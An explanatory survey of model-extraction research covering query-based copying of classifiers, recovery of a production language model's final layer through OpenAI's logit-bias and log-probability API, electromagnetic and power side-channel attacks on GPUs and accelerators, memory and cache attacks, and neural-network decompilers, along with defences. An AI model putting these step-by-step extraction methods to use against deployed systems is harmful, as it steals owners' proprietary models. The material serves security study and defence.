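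Jagielski and colleagues measured how many queries an attacker needs to train a substitute model when they have plenty of relevant images but no labels. The largest victim was an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram pictures. To attack it, they used 1.3 million public images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. One smaller victim classified house numbers (SVHN), and another classified small pictures of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). For each of these, the attacker had the victim's training images without their labels.

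| Victim | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Victim's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 250 | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| House numbers | 4,000 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Animals and vehicles | 250 | 88.0% | 95.8% | 88.8% |
| Animals and vehicles | 4,000 | 93.3% | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| Instagram-trained classifier (top five answers) | about 130,000 | 86.2% | 97.2% | 88.2% |
| Instagram-trained classifier (top five answers) | about 1.3 million | 94.3% | 97.2% | 96.2% |

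The low query counts for the two smaller victims depend on MixMatch, which also trains the copy on unlabelled images, using labels the copy predicts. Without it, 250 queries gave only 79.3 per cent accuracy on house numbers and 53.4 per cent on animals and vehicles. An attacker would need thousands of relevant images to benefit from MixMatch.

For the Instagram-trained classifier, training on the victim's answers helped surprisingly little. The copy reached 94.3 per cent, while a network of the same design trained on ImageNet's ordinary labels reached 93.7 per cent. The attacker mainly avoided having to label 1.3 million pictures, and the copy did not reach the quality that the victim had gained from a billion private pictures.

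Jagielski and colleagues also tested how closely a trained copy can agree with its victim. They trained networks on a victim's answers for pictures of clothing, varying the random starting weights and the order of the training images. When both differed from the victim's, the copy and victim agreed on 93.4 per cent of test images. When both matched, agreement rose only to 93.7 per cent, because graphics processors still introduce small random differences in rounding. On images of random noise, agreement was 60.2 per cent when both differed.

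Their own copy of the house-number classifier reached 97.6 per cent, so 93 per cent isn't a general ceiling. The 93 per cent figure does suggest, though, that more queries won't turn a trained copy into a functionally equivalent one. Their direct attack on the weights, an early form of the attacks in the previous section, produced a copy that disagreed with a 100,000-parameter network on only 2 of 10,000 test images. But it used about 1.2 million queries and worked only on networks with a single hidden layer.

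### Limits, alarms and altered answers

A provider can limit how many queries each customer sends, but a limit strict enough to stop the 650 queries against Amazon's digit classifier would also stop many honest customers. The door lock from the earlier sections is better protected because each attempt takes time. The labels-only attack on small neural networks averaged 108,200 queries for networks of about 1,100 parameters. At ten seconds per face, that would take twelve and a half days without a break, and a face recogniser is far larger than those networks.

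*PRADA* (2018) looks for unusual queries rather than a large number of them. It measures the distances between a customer's inputs and raises an alarm when their distribution no longer resembles that of ordinary use. This is suited to detecting attacks that alter a few images in small steps, which produce an unnatural pattern of distances. Jagielski and colleagues point out that attackers can avoid such detectors by choosing all their inputs in advance. Their own method of training a substitute model does this, using ordinary photographs as queries.

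Other defences alter the model's answers. Prediction Poisoning, listed in the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), changes the returned scores so that training on them pushes the weights of a thief's copy in a wrong direction. But honest customers need the top label to stay correct, so a thief can ignore the scores and train on the labels alone.

Hiding some of the scores did not make the model harder to copy in the one direct test by Jagielski and colleagues. With about 130,000 queries to the Instagram-trained classifier, copies trained on the top five scores reached 86.7 per cent fidelity, and copies trained on all 1,000 reached 86.4 per cent. (The table's 88.2 per cent comes from an improved training method.) The researchers say that restricted or perturbed scores do defeat their direct attack on the weights, which is as sensitive to small errors as its successors. Training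 a copy tolerates such errors because it averages over many answers.

Defenders can also change the model itself. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted in the victim model during training, made later extraction less effective.

### The last layer of a production language model

The cryptanalytic attacks available in 2024 did not work on language models, because these models accept words rather than arbitrary numbers, contain components the attacks can't handle, and are orders of magnitude too large. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore started from the output end and recovered a single layer.

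A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the network turns the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state, where *h* is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix *W* to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden width. The open LLaMA models, for example, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

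Take a model with four tokens and a hidden width of 2, whose last layer turns the hidden state (*a*, *b*) into the logits (*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, 2*a* − *b*). An attacker sends three prompts and receives:

- (1, 1, 2, 1)
- (2, 1, 3, 3)
- (3, 1, 4, 5)

The third list is twice the second minus the first. If the attacker sends more prompts, every new list will also be a combination of the first two, because each list comes from only two hidden numbers. The number of independent lists, called the rank of the matrix of collected scores, is therefore the hidden width, and the attacker can find it without seeing *a* or *b*.

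Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues instead compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and look for where they suddenly become tiny. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the drop came within one place of the correct position once they had slightly more than 2,048 lists. The method reported 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768. They found that the results differed because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

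No production service they knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the final scores, for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number to the logits of chosen tokens, a setting called logit bias, to ban words or steer the output. With a large bias, an attacker could bring four other tokens at a time into the top five alongside the most likely one. Converting logits to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. Subtracting the known bias then gave the attacker those four tokens' logits relative to the most likely token's. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), who found the same weakness independently, calculated in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that this takes about 25,000 requests per prompt for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

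With OpenAI's permission, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues attacked five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width of a different version of gpt-3.5-turbo at 4,096, at a cost below $1,000. Their estimate is partly a guess. The singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650, and they chose 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and faulty answers can only raise the measured value. Their estimate of about 7 billion active parameters is weaker still, since it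 relies on comparison with other models of that width.

Different weights can give the same outputs, as with the rescaled neurons in the previous section. The attack therefore finds *W* only up to multiplication by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix, and the recovered layer is not exactly the one OpenAI stored. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing this one.

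### How the interfaces changed

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. The researchers had suggested, among other things, forbidding requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can still adjust the biases until another token replaces it, then use those biases to calculate the difference between the two tokens' logits. The best such method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the original attack.

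Finlayson and colleagues add that the high cost may apply only once. An attacker who has collected a number of independent lists equal to the hidden width can work out a new list from a small part of it, and could share the collected lists with others. The researchers think removing logit bias altogether would be effective, but customers would lose a useful feature.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues also considered limiting the number of logit-bias queries per prompt. This could hide the width, but the provider would have to track every user's queries and pool them across accounts, because one attacker can open many. They also misled the attacker by adding carefully scaled random noise through extra columns of *W*, which made GPT-2 Small appear 1,024 wide instead of 768 without materially affecting its predictions.

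Even when an interface returns scores for only the most likely tokens, those scores can leak information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the 20 highest logits allowed better-than-chance guesses about details of the input unrelated to the user's question. These leaks don't reveal information about the weights.

### Copied skill and recovered weights

The last-layer matrix from ada can't generate text on its own, so it is of little use to an attacker who wants the model's abilities. Distillation is a more direct way to copy them. The attacker sends prompts, collects the answers, and trains another language model to produce similar ones. AI companies have reported campaigns of this kind against their models. Limits on log-probabilities and logit bias don't prevent distillation, because the attacker needs only the text that every customer receives.

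The resulting model keeps its own architecture, and training does not force its weights to resemble the victim's. It may answer the collected kinds of prompt well but behave differently on other inputs, as the clothing classifiers did on random noise. This matters more to someone preparing adversarial examples than to a competitor. The clothing classifiers agreed on only 67.1 per cent of adversarial images.

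The two groups that recovered a language model's width did not try to copy its abilities, so their results can't be compared directly with distillation. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues leave open whether stealing weights through an API threatens developers more than distillation already does.

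## Laboratory experiments on the hardware

A remote attacker sees only a network's outputs, but an attacker with a probe next to the chip can also measure physical signals from the computation. Transistors draw current when they switch, and changing currents create electromagnetic fields. Power use and emissions therefore vary with the instructions a chip executes and the numbers it handles. As Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recount in *BarraCUDA* (2023), academic side-channel analysis began in the 1990s with attacks on smartcards and other cryptographic devices. Attackers on a neural network look for its weights instead of a short secret key. A network can have millions of weights, and most of the attacks below recover only a small part of them.

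### Guessing a weight from its emissions

An early demonstration was *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019), which used timing and electromagnetic emissions to attack small networks on two microcontrollers.

Timing helps identify the activation functions. A ReLU only compares a number with zero, while softmax, which turns a layer's outputs into probabilities, computes an exponential for each output and divides by their sum. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues report in their 2024 review of physical attacks that execution time is enough to tell these two apart. Sigmoid and tanh take about the same time, but a later group distinguished them by their power use. The time a layer takes also reveals roughly how many neurons it has.

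To find a weight, the attacker guesses its value, predicts what the chip would emit if the guess were right, and compares the prediction with the measurements. Attackers often assume that the chip emits more when the number it is handling has more ones in binary.

Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7, which the attacker knows. The probe measures 21, 19, 41 and 29 in arbitrary units. Three guesses give these predictions:

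| Guess | Products | Ones in each product | Correlation with the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 6, 10, 14 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | −0.08 |

The guess of 3 fits best, but 6 would fit equally well, because doubling a number shifts its binary digits one place left without changing the number of ones. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues note that attackers can get better results by predicting how many bits flip when the chip overwrites one stored number with another. Suppose the chip is keeping a running total of 2 and the next input is 1. A weight of 3 changes the total from 0010 to 0101, which flips three bits, while a weight of 6 changes it to 1000, which flips two.

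The running total also keeps the number of guesses manageable. A chip computes a weighted sum step by step, so an attacker who has recovered the first weight knows the total so far and can go on to the second. Nine weights with 256 possible values each therefore require 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses instead of 256^9. Real recordings, called traces, contain much more noise than this example, so the attacker may need thousands or millions of them.

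*CSI NN* recovered seven bits of each 32-bit weight, according to Horváth, Lauret and colleagues. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) report in *TPUXtract* that *CSI NN* did not recover the biases, the stride and padding of convolutions, or the weights on the more powerful of the two microcontrollers.

### Weights from a graphics processor

Graphics processors (GPUs) are harder to attack this way because they run many calculations at once and their timing varies between runs. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues know of no earlier physical attack that recovered weights from a GPU. Their attack, BarraCUDA, targeted two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano.

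The attackers first practised on a device identical to the target. They ran a network with the victim's architecture on it and disassembled the code that Nvidia's TensorRT had generated, to find the order in which the code added up the products. Then they made many recordings with one weight fixed and many with that weight changing at random. The two sets differed at the points where the chip was processing that weight.

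They removed the target's heat sink, placed a probe beside some capacitors and recorded its readings while the network processed known inputs. They then used the guessing procedure described above, with about 35,000 candidates for each 16-bit weight.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating-point | 8-bit integer |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
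| Collecting and aligning traces | 11 to 12 days | 2 days |
| Computing one weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 from two layers | 316 from one layer |

The target was a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with millions of parameters, filled with random weights. Extracting a million weights at six minutes each would take one computer more than eleven years, although the work can be divided among many computers. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues say that extracting the whole model was beyond their resources but within those of a well-funded company or state. They show detailed results for only a few weights, and they could not measure how well a copy would work because they never had a complete one.

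The 8-bit network has fewer possible values per weight, but it proved harder to attack beyond the first layer. The Orin Nano multiplies four pairs of numbers in a single instruction and adds the results. In deeper layers, an attacker therefore has to guess four weights together, with 2^32 (about four billion) possible combinations. If three of the four inputs are zero, only one weight affects the result. The researchers used this method on a separate network with a single dense layer, where they could set the inputs directly. For a deeper layer, the attacker would have to find network inputs that produce zeros in the right places, and the researchers leave open whether this works in practice.

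BarraCUDA involved a good deal of binary analysis, but the attacker disassembled code from their own practice network and never read the victim's program. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to follow its guidelines for preventing physical access.

### Layers from a commercial accelerator

Kurian and colleagues attacked Google's Edge TPU, a chip designed specifically to run neural networks. Google has not published the chip's instruction set or internal design. The researchers recovered the settings of each layer, but no weights.

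Earlier attacks that tried to recover a network's architecture often trained a classifier on recordings of known networks, and the classifier failed on designs it had never seen. Training it on every possible design is impractical because a layer's emissions depend on the layers before it, which determine the size of its input. Kurian and colleagues count 5,528 possible configurations for a single layer, so a classifier for all two-layer networks would need about 30 million categories.

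They avoided this by recovering one layer at a time:

1. They recorded the victim network once.
2. They loaded networks of their own onto the chip, one for each possible first layer, and recorded each of them once.
3. They kept the first layer whose recording correlated best with the beginning of the victim's.
4. They built a new set of networks that all started with this recovered layer, to test every possible second layer, and continued in the same way to the end.

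Each layer takes about three hours. At that rate, the smallest of their 18 test networks, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days, and the largest, with 242 layers, about a month. They report an average accuracy of 99.91 per cent. In one of the few errors, they counted 963 neurons in a layer of 965.

However, 17 of those 18 networks contain operators that combine the results of two earlier layers, and a recording does not show where the second input comes from. When the operator adds its inputs, Kurian and colleagues can find the source by setting the victim's weights to zero one layer at a time and watching the emissions fall, but an attacker who could do that would already have considerable control over the victim's model. The method does not work for operators that join two results end to end. In their tests, they assumed that the attacker would guess the connections correctly.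 A wrong guess does not disturb the recovery of later layers, but it leaves the attacker with a network that differs from the victim's.

An electromagnetic attack can also recover a network's inputs from the Edge TPU, as Pankner, Gnad and colleagues show in *Leaking at the Edge*. On another chip, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues identified which handwritten digit a network was reading in 88.6 per cent of cases, without knowing the architecture or weights. On the imaginary door lock from the earlier sections, such an attack would threaten the residents' privacy more than the maker's network.

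### Listening to wires and flipping bits

The wires between chips carry a model's actual values, so an attacker who can record those values has less to guess. In a computer with a separate graphics card, the processor sends the weights and commands to the card over a connection called PCIe. *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Hermes attack monitored this unencrypted traffic and recovered the model without loss. It also describes DeepSniffer, an attack that works out the architecture from the amount of data moving to and from memory.

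A Hermes attacker who can read the traffic doesn't need millions of recordings. Encrypting the traffic would stop this form of the attack, although researchers have also attacked trusted execution environments through their memory connections. The imaginary lock runs its network on a microcontroller and has no graphics card, but if it keeps its weights in a separate memory chip, an attacker could try to listen to the connection between that chip and the microcontroller.

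Memory can also leak data through errors. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, and repeatedly accessing one row of bits can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows until some bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. Whether a bit flips depends partly on the values of the bits around it. An attacker can therefore get clues about a victim's data by placing their own data beside it, causing the disturbance, and checking which of their own bits have flipped.

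DeepSteal (2022) used this effect to read some of the bits in a network's weights. Those bits alone were not enough for a working model, so the attack trained a substitute whose weights had to be consistent with them. The attacker has to run software on the victim's machine but does not need to touch the hardware.

Bit flips can also damage a network. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with catastrophic effects* describes GPUHammer, an attack on the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. The researchers found that a single flip in a weight's exponent could greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In the 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. An attacker may therefore be able to ruin a network without knowing most of its weights.

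### Attackers on the same machine

A DeepSteal attacker runs code on the same machine as the target network. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, call this remote access because nobody touches the device. But a customer who can only send queries to the network cannot carry out such attacks.

Many co-located attackers watch the shared cache. In Flush+Reload, the attacker removes a piece of shared code from the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to load again. If it loads quickly, the victim has used it in the meantime. In Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the cache with their own data and later checks which data the victim has pushed out. Prime+Probe also works when the two programs share no code.

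Cache Telepathy uses the first kind of observation. The attacker watches when a victim calls functions in a shared library and reconstructs the sequence of layers from those calls. The number of calls can also reveal a layer's dimensions. If the library multiplies matrices in blocks of four rows and the attacker counts 16 blocks, the matrix has between 61 and 64 rows.

A network compiled ahead of time may contain its own function for each operator, which leaves an attacker no shared library to watch. Its loops still read weights and inputs in a pattern that depends on the operator and its dimensions, so compilation alone does not prevent cache attacks. DeepCache targets such networks. Mohammadi and colleagues list it with Cache Telepathy among the attacks that reconstruct convolutional networks from cache activity, and neither attack needs to read the binary.

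Anwar and colleagues used less detailed information. Their attack, InferNet, uses a GPU profiler, a tool that developers normally use to find slow parts of their programs. The profiler lists the GPU functions that a network called and how long each took, but not their order. The researchers combined this list with figures such as memory and power use, and trained a classifier to recognise 90 network implementations, including image classifiers and language models. Sixty of the implementations were in PyTorch and 30 in TensorFlow.

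The classifier identified all of them correctly from a complete profile, and nearly all from only the three most informative function measurements. When Anwar and colleagues tried it across different GPUs, accuracy was 75 per cent. The attack also needs a system that lets one user see the profile of another's program. Anwar and colleagues consider this assumption more realistic than assuming the attacker has the binary.

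The 100 per cent figure is not comparable with TPUXtract's 99.91 per cent. InferNet picks one name from a list of 90, and if the victim's architecture isn't on the list, it can at best name a similar one. That choice provides about 6.5 bits of information. TPUXtract's attacker chooses among 5,528 configurations for every layer, or almost 350 bits for a 28-layer network. Anwar and colleagues also report 100 per cent accuracy on modified architectures, but the name of a known model does not describe the modifications.

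Still, knowing a model's name is often useful because, as Anwar and colleagues point out, many developers adapt a public pre-trained model to their own task. An attacker who identifies the public model can download it and get most of the architecture and weights that the victim started from. The attacker can then use it as the starting point for a substitute, as in the remote attacks of the previous section, but does not know what the owner added or changed.

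Anwar and colleagues compare InferNet with six earlier attacks of this kind, which chose from shorter lists of 5 to 20 candidates. Most of these attacks were 99 or 100 per cent accurate, but high accuracy on a short list is weaker evidence than it sounds, particularly if the candidates look very different from one another.

### What the attacker has to know beforehand

According to Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, attacks on weights require an unprotected target, an identical device to practice on, the exact inputs and the architecture. Without the inputs and architecture, the attacker can't predict any intermediate results.

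The attacker may be able to recover the architecture first, as Kurian and colleagues did. But most attacks on architectures narrow the search by assuming a common design, for example by considering only a few activation functions or only square convolution grids. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues tested the assumption of square grids by recording a 1 × 4 and a 2 × 2 grid. The recordings looked almost the same, apart from a slight difference in timing. An attacker who expects a square could easily mistake the 1 × 4 grid for the 2 × 2 one, and the error would carry over into the search for weights.

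Exact inputs are harder to supply on the lock. An attacker can hold a photograph in front of the camera, but other software crops and resizes the image before the network receives it, and small changes in light alter the pixel values. An attacker who can feed values directly into the network probably has enough control over the device to try reading the weights from memory. A debugging port, like the one Wu and colleagues used to copy a program off a board, would make most of the measurements unnecessary.

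Small errors can also ruin a copy. To attack the second layer, the attacker has to calculate its inputs using the weights recovered from the first, so errors build up from layer to layer. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues simulated this by adding random noise to the weights of trained image classifiers. MobileNet needed a correlation above 0.9994 between its original and noisy weights to stay above 77.8 per cent accuracy. The researchers put the best extraction accuracy so far at 99.75 per cent and conclude that current methods could not produce a good copy of MobileNet. The comparison is rough, because correlation and extraction accuracy may not measure the same thing. DenseNet-121 needed a correlation of only 0.997 to stay above 80 per cent accuracy, although it has far more layers.

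These errors matter less when each weight has only a few possible values, because the attacker can recover it exactly. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues report that the best attack recovered every weight in binary networks, where each weight has only two possible values. Quantisation may therefore help an attacker with a probe, although it makes the cryptanalytic attacks from an earlier section harder. This advantage can disappear when the chip combines several weights in one instruction, as BarraCUDA's results on the Orin Nano show.

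Most papers on extracting weights have demonstrated their method on a single 3 × 3 grid of weights. The work grows in proportion to the number of weights, so an attacker could in principle recover the rest the same way. However, none of these experiments has recovered all the parameters of a network with millions of them from power use or emissions.

### Masking and shuffling

Both main countermeasures come from cryptography. Masking hides the numbers the chip handles. To multiply a secret weight *w* by an input of 7, the chip could draw a random number, say 12, and separately compute *w* × 12 and *w* × (7 − 12). The two products add up to 7*w*. The attacker knows the input, but the random number changes every time, so they can't predict either product. They can still try to combine measurements of both products, but this takes more traces.

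Masking is easy for multiplication and addition but harder for a ReLU, because the chip has to determine whether the sum is positive without ever combining its two parts in unmasked form. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues describe hardware designs that do this for binary networks.

Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications. If the chip processes nine weights in a new random order each time, the attacker's target weight comes up at a given moment in only about one in nine recordings, so the correlation drops to about a ninth. The number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so the attacker needs roughly 81 times as many. BarraCUDA's attack on the Orin Nano needed 300,000 traces for an average weight, and with shuffling it would need about 24 million. Shuffling also hides which products are already in the running total, so the real attack would probably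 be harder still.

Horváth, Lauret and colleagues state that such protections reduce speed and take up chip area, and Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues warn that masking may be too slow for systems that must respond in real time. Neither group gives figures. In the masking example above, the chip does two multiplications instead of one and needs a fresh random number each time, which matters on a processor as small as the lock's.

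Kurian and colleagues propose inserting dummy operations between layers or changing the order of layers where the network allows it. Either change would disturb the alignment their attack depends on, but they tested neither. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues suggest starting the chip's running total at the secret bias instead of zero, which should add almost no overhead. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which in the 16-bit format means about four billion combinations instead of 65,536. This does not work for the 8-bit networks they tested, because those store their biases in a different format from the running total.

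## Experiments on compiled programs: the first neural network decompilers

An attacker with the compiled program doesn't need to infer the weights from power use or emissions, because the program contains them. But the weights are unlabelled, so the attacker has to work out which numbers belong together, in what order, and what the program does with them. Around 2022, researchers built several tools that do this automatically.

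### From a model to machine code

A compiler such as TVM or Glow starts from a graph that lists a network's operators and the connections between them. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables*, describe the stages that lead from this graph to the finished program:

1. Simplifying the graph. The compiler calculates in advance whatever does not depend on the input. It also merges neighbouring operators, which engineers call operator fusion, so that the program needn't store and reload the results in between. It may rearrange the weights in memory so that the chip can load four or eight of them at once.
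2. Breaking operators into basic arithmetic. A fully connected layer, for example, becomes a matrix multiplication followed by an addition.
3. Scheduling the loops. The compiler chooses the order of the calculations and may unroll a loop, which means writing out its passes one after another. Some compilers search through a great many such choices for the fastest.
4. Generating code. Each operator, or group of fused operators, usually becomes one function in machine code.

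For example, suppose a convolution slides a 2 × 2 grid of weights over a 3 × 3 picture. The picture's rows are *a b c*, *d e f* and *g h i*, and the grid's rows are *w x* and *y z*. The first of the four outputs is *aw* + *bx* + *dy* + *ez*. The second, one step to the right, is *bw* + *cx* + *ey* + *fz*. Simple code for this uses four nested loops. Two move the grid across and down the picture, and two go through the weights in the grid. A compiler may unroll the innermost loop and, if a ReLU follows the convolution, fuse the two operations. The function then computes the first output directly as max(0, *aw* + *bx* + *dy* + *ez*).

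The compiled code has no operator names and no markers between one set of weights and the next. Some of the information the compiler discards is permanently lost. For example, many networks contain batch normalisation, an operator that rescales and shifts a layer's results by amounts fixed in training. When optimisation is on, compilers typically merge it into the preceding convolution. If the convolution has a weight of 2 and the normalisation multiplies by 3, the program stores only 6, which is not enough to recover the original two numbers.

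A compiler has to preserve a network's arithmetic, or the program would give wrong answers. Without optimisation, TVM compiled VGG16, an image classifier with 41 operators and 138 million parameters, into about 40,000 instructions in 215 functions. Glow compiled it into fewer than 6,000 instructions in 33 functions. The two programs look very different, but both have to multiply the same inputs by the same weights and add up the products.

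Ordinary decompilers translate machine code into C, which preserves this arithmetic without making it much easier to understand. Wu and colleagues show that one of them, Hex-Rays, turned a single compiled convolution into more than 200 lines of nested loops, full of instructions that process several numbers at once. The C code also changed with the compiler, the chip and the size of the grid, so an attacker can't just search it for a known pattern. Such decompilers also don't identify the operators or how they connect.

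### Recognising the operators

To rebuild a network, an attacker needs the type of each operator, the connections between operators, their dimensions and settings, and the parameters. The attacker usually identifies the types first, because an operator's type determines what else to look for.

DnD, the decompiler by Wu and colleagues, identifies an operator by the formula it computes. It first picks out candidate functions, those that contain nested loops or call mathematical routines such as exponentials. The function that calls the most candidates presumably runs the whole network, so DnD drops any candidate that this function does not call.

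DnD then uses symbolic execution, which runs code with symbols in place of numbers. If a program doubles its input and adds 3, the result is 2*x* + 3. Loops normally make this impractical, because the analysis has to cover both leaving the loop and continuing after every pass, and the possibilities multiply. DnD avoids the problem by going through each loop only once. This is enough for most operators, because every pass does the same arithmetic on different numbers.

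Before this step, DnD finds each loop's counter, its starting value, its step and the number of passes. It uses the counters as symbols. For the small convolution, with *i* and *j* for the position in the output and *u* and *v* for the position in the grid, it obtains:

*output*(*i*, *j*) = sum over *u* and *v* of *input*(*i* + *u*, *j* + *v*) · *weight*(*u*, *v*)

If the compiler has unrolled a loop, DnD looks for the repeated pattern in the formulas and turns it back into a loop. If a fused function ends with an activation function such as a ReLU, DnD splits it into two operators.

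Finally, DnD compares the formula with a set of templates. Wu and colleagues made these by compiling an example of each operator with Glow and analysing it in the same way. The comparison ignores differences that do not affect the result, such as *a* + *b* instead of *b* + *a*. A convolution and a fully connected layer both appear as sums of products, so DnD tells them apart by the number of loops, which is two for a fully connected layer and at least four for a convolution.

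DnD could make templates for only 59 of the 70 kinds of operator used in the 37 public models that Wu and colleagues collected. Those 59 were enough to cover 30 of the models. Most of the other 11 sort or search data, or take their own earlier results as input.

BTD ("Bin to DNN"), the decompiler by Liu and colleagues, recognises an operator from its instructions before working out any formula. The researchers compiled 15 public image classifiers and trained a small network to label the resulting functions with the operators they implement. BTD splits the names of a function's instructions into common parts, so that `mulps` and `vmulps`, two variants of the same multiplication instruction, share a part. The network then processes these parts much as a language model processes words. A function can receive several labels if the compiler has fused several operators into it.

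For ResNet18, another image classifier, BTD labelled every function correctly in the Glow programs and between 98.15 and 100 per cent in the TVM programs. Some errors occurred because a ReLU followed a convolution so often in the training data that BTD also reported one in a function that had none. BTD can catch this mistake once it has the function's formula, because a ReLU must appear there as a maximum. With this and similar checks, all the labels were correct.

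*LibSteal*, by Zhang, Wang and Wu, uses the sizes of a function's input and output to narrow down which operator it could implement before comparing any code. TVM makes each function check that its data has the expected dimensions. In one function from VGG16, the input checks contain the numbers 1, 64, 32 and 32, which mean one picture with 64 channels (layers of values, like the red, green and blue layers of a photograph), each 32 × 32. The output checks contain 1, 64, 16 and 16, so the operator halves the height and width and keeps the number of channels.

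Several operators could do this. Max pooling replaces each 2 × 2 block with its largest number, and average pooling replaces it with the mean. For a block containing 1, 4, 2 and 5, max pooling gives 5 and average pooling gives 3. A convolution with 64 output channels that moves a 2 × 2 grid two places at a time also fits, because (32 − 2)/2 + 1 = 16.

LibSteal compiles these candidates and extracts the loops from each function. A trained model turns the loops into lists of numbers, which LibSteal compares with the list for the unknown function. Max pooling scored 0.94, average pooling 0.52 and the convolution 0.27, so LibSteal chose max pooling. Average pooling came second because it moves through the picture in the same way as max pooling but does different arithmetic at each position, while the convolution also has more loops. LibSteal can find the right answer only if that answer is among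 the candidates.

A fourth tool, NNReverse, identifies each unknown function by finding its closest match in a database of known ones. It compares functions by their instructions and the possible paths through their code. In *Learning to Reverse DNNs from AI Programs Automatically*, Chen, Khanpour and colleagues (2022) collected more than 80,000 functions for four hardware platforms. For functions from vision models, NNReverse reached a precision of 0.83 (the share of its matches that were correct) and a recall of 0.87 (the share of correct matches that it found). For language models, the figures were 0.72 and 0.69. If one match in six is wrong, the reconstruction of a network with 20 different functions will almost always contain an error. Chen and colleagues nonetheless report that they rebuilt real-world networks in a case study without losing accuracy.

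Matching code works because compilers produce similar functions for different networks. In *FlatD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compiled VGG16 and ResNet50 with TVM and found their softmax functions almost identical. But this similarity can also make a classifier look better than it is. *NeuroDeX*, which presents a later decompiler, reports that 57.9 per cent of BTD's training data for TVM, and 18.3 per cent for Glow, also appeared in its test data. After retraining on a new split of the data, BTD's classifier made too many errors for direct use even within one compiler version, and did poorly on versions absent from its training data.

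A real attacker may also benefit from some of this overlap, since anyone can compile public networks and will find similar functions in a victim's program. BTD's accuracy figures are therefore more convincing for networks made of familiar parts than for unusual ones. Liu and colleagues argue that compiler updates rarely affect BTD. Of 4,292 changes to TVM in two years, they found only three that substantially altered how it generates code for ordinary processors, and none of the three would have affected BTD. This argument is stronger for the formulas that BTD extracts later than for its classifier, which depends on the exact instructions.

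### Finding the connections

In a compiled network, one operator writes its results to memory and another reads them. DnD calculates which addresses each operator reads and writes. If one function writes its four outputs to addresses 1000 to 1015 and a later function reads its input from those addresses, DnD connects the two. DnD also finds shortcuts that skip several operators this way.

BTD gets the same information by running the program under Intel's Pin, a monitoring tool that records the addresses the program passes to each function. One input in the right format is enough, even a meaningless picture, because every picture goes through all the operators.

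LibSteal has a harder task because it assumes that the attacker has only the code library, which contains the network's functions. TVM can also write a graph file with the connections and a file with the parameters. Without the graph file, LibSteal has to guess the connections from the dimensions of each function's input and output. For example, a function whose output is 64 channels of 16 × 16 can come before any function that expects an input of that size.

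Even so, the library contains each distinct function only once, however often the network uses it. LibSteal assumes that each convolution or pooling function occurs once, and allows repetition only for supporting operators such as ReLU. It therefore leaves out layers in the many modern designs that repeat the same block.

NNReverse avoids the problem by reading the connections from the graph file. It takes the weights from the parameter file and analyzes the code only to identify the operator types. Chen and colleagues point out that a program compiled this way needs all three files to run, so a customer who has the whole product has all three. But if a maker packs everything into a single program, NNReverse has no graph file to read.

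### Reading the dimensions and parameters

Once DnD has a formula and the connections, it can read most dimensions from the number of times each loop runs. In the small convolution, the loops over the grid and the output run twice each, so both are 2 × 2. A padded convolution has to check whether the grid extends past the picture's edge, so DnD detects padding by finding these checks in the code. It calculates the step length from the other sizes.

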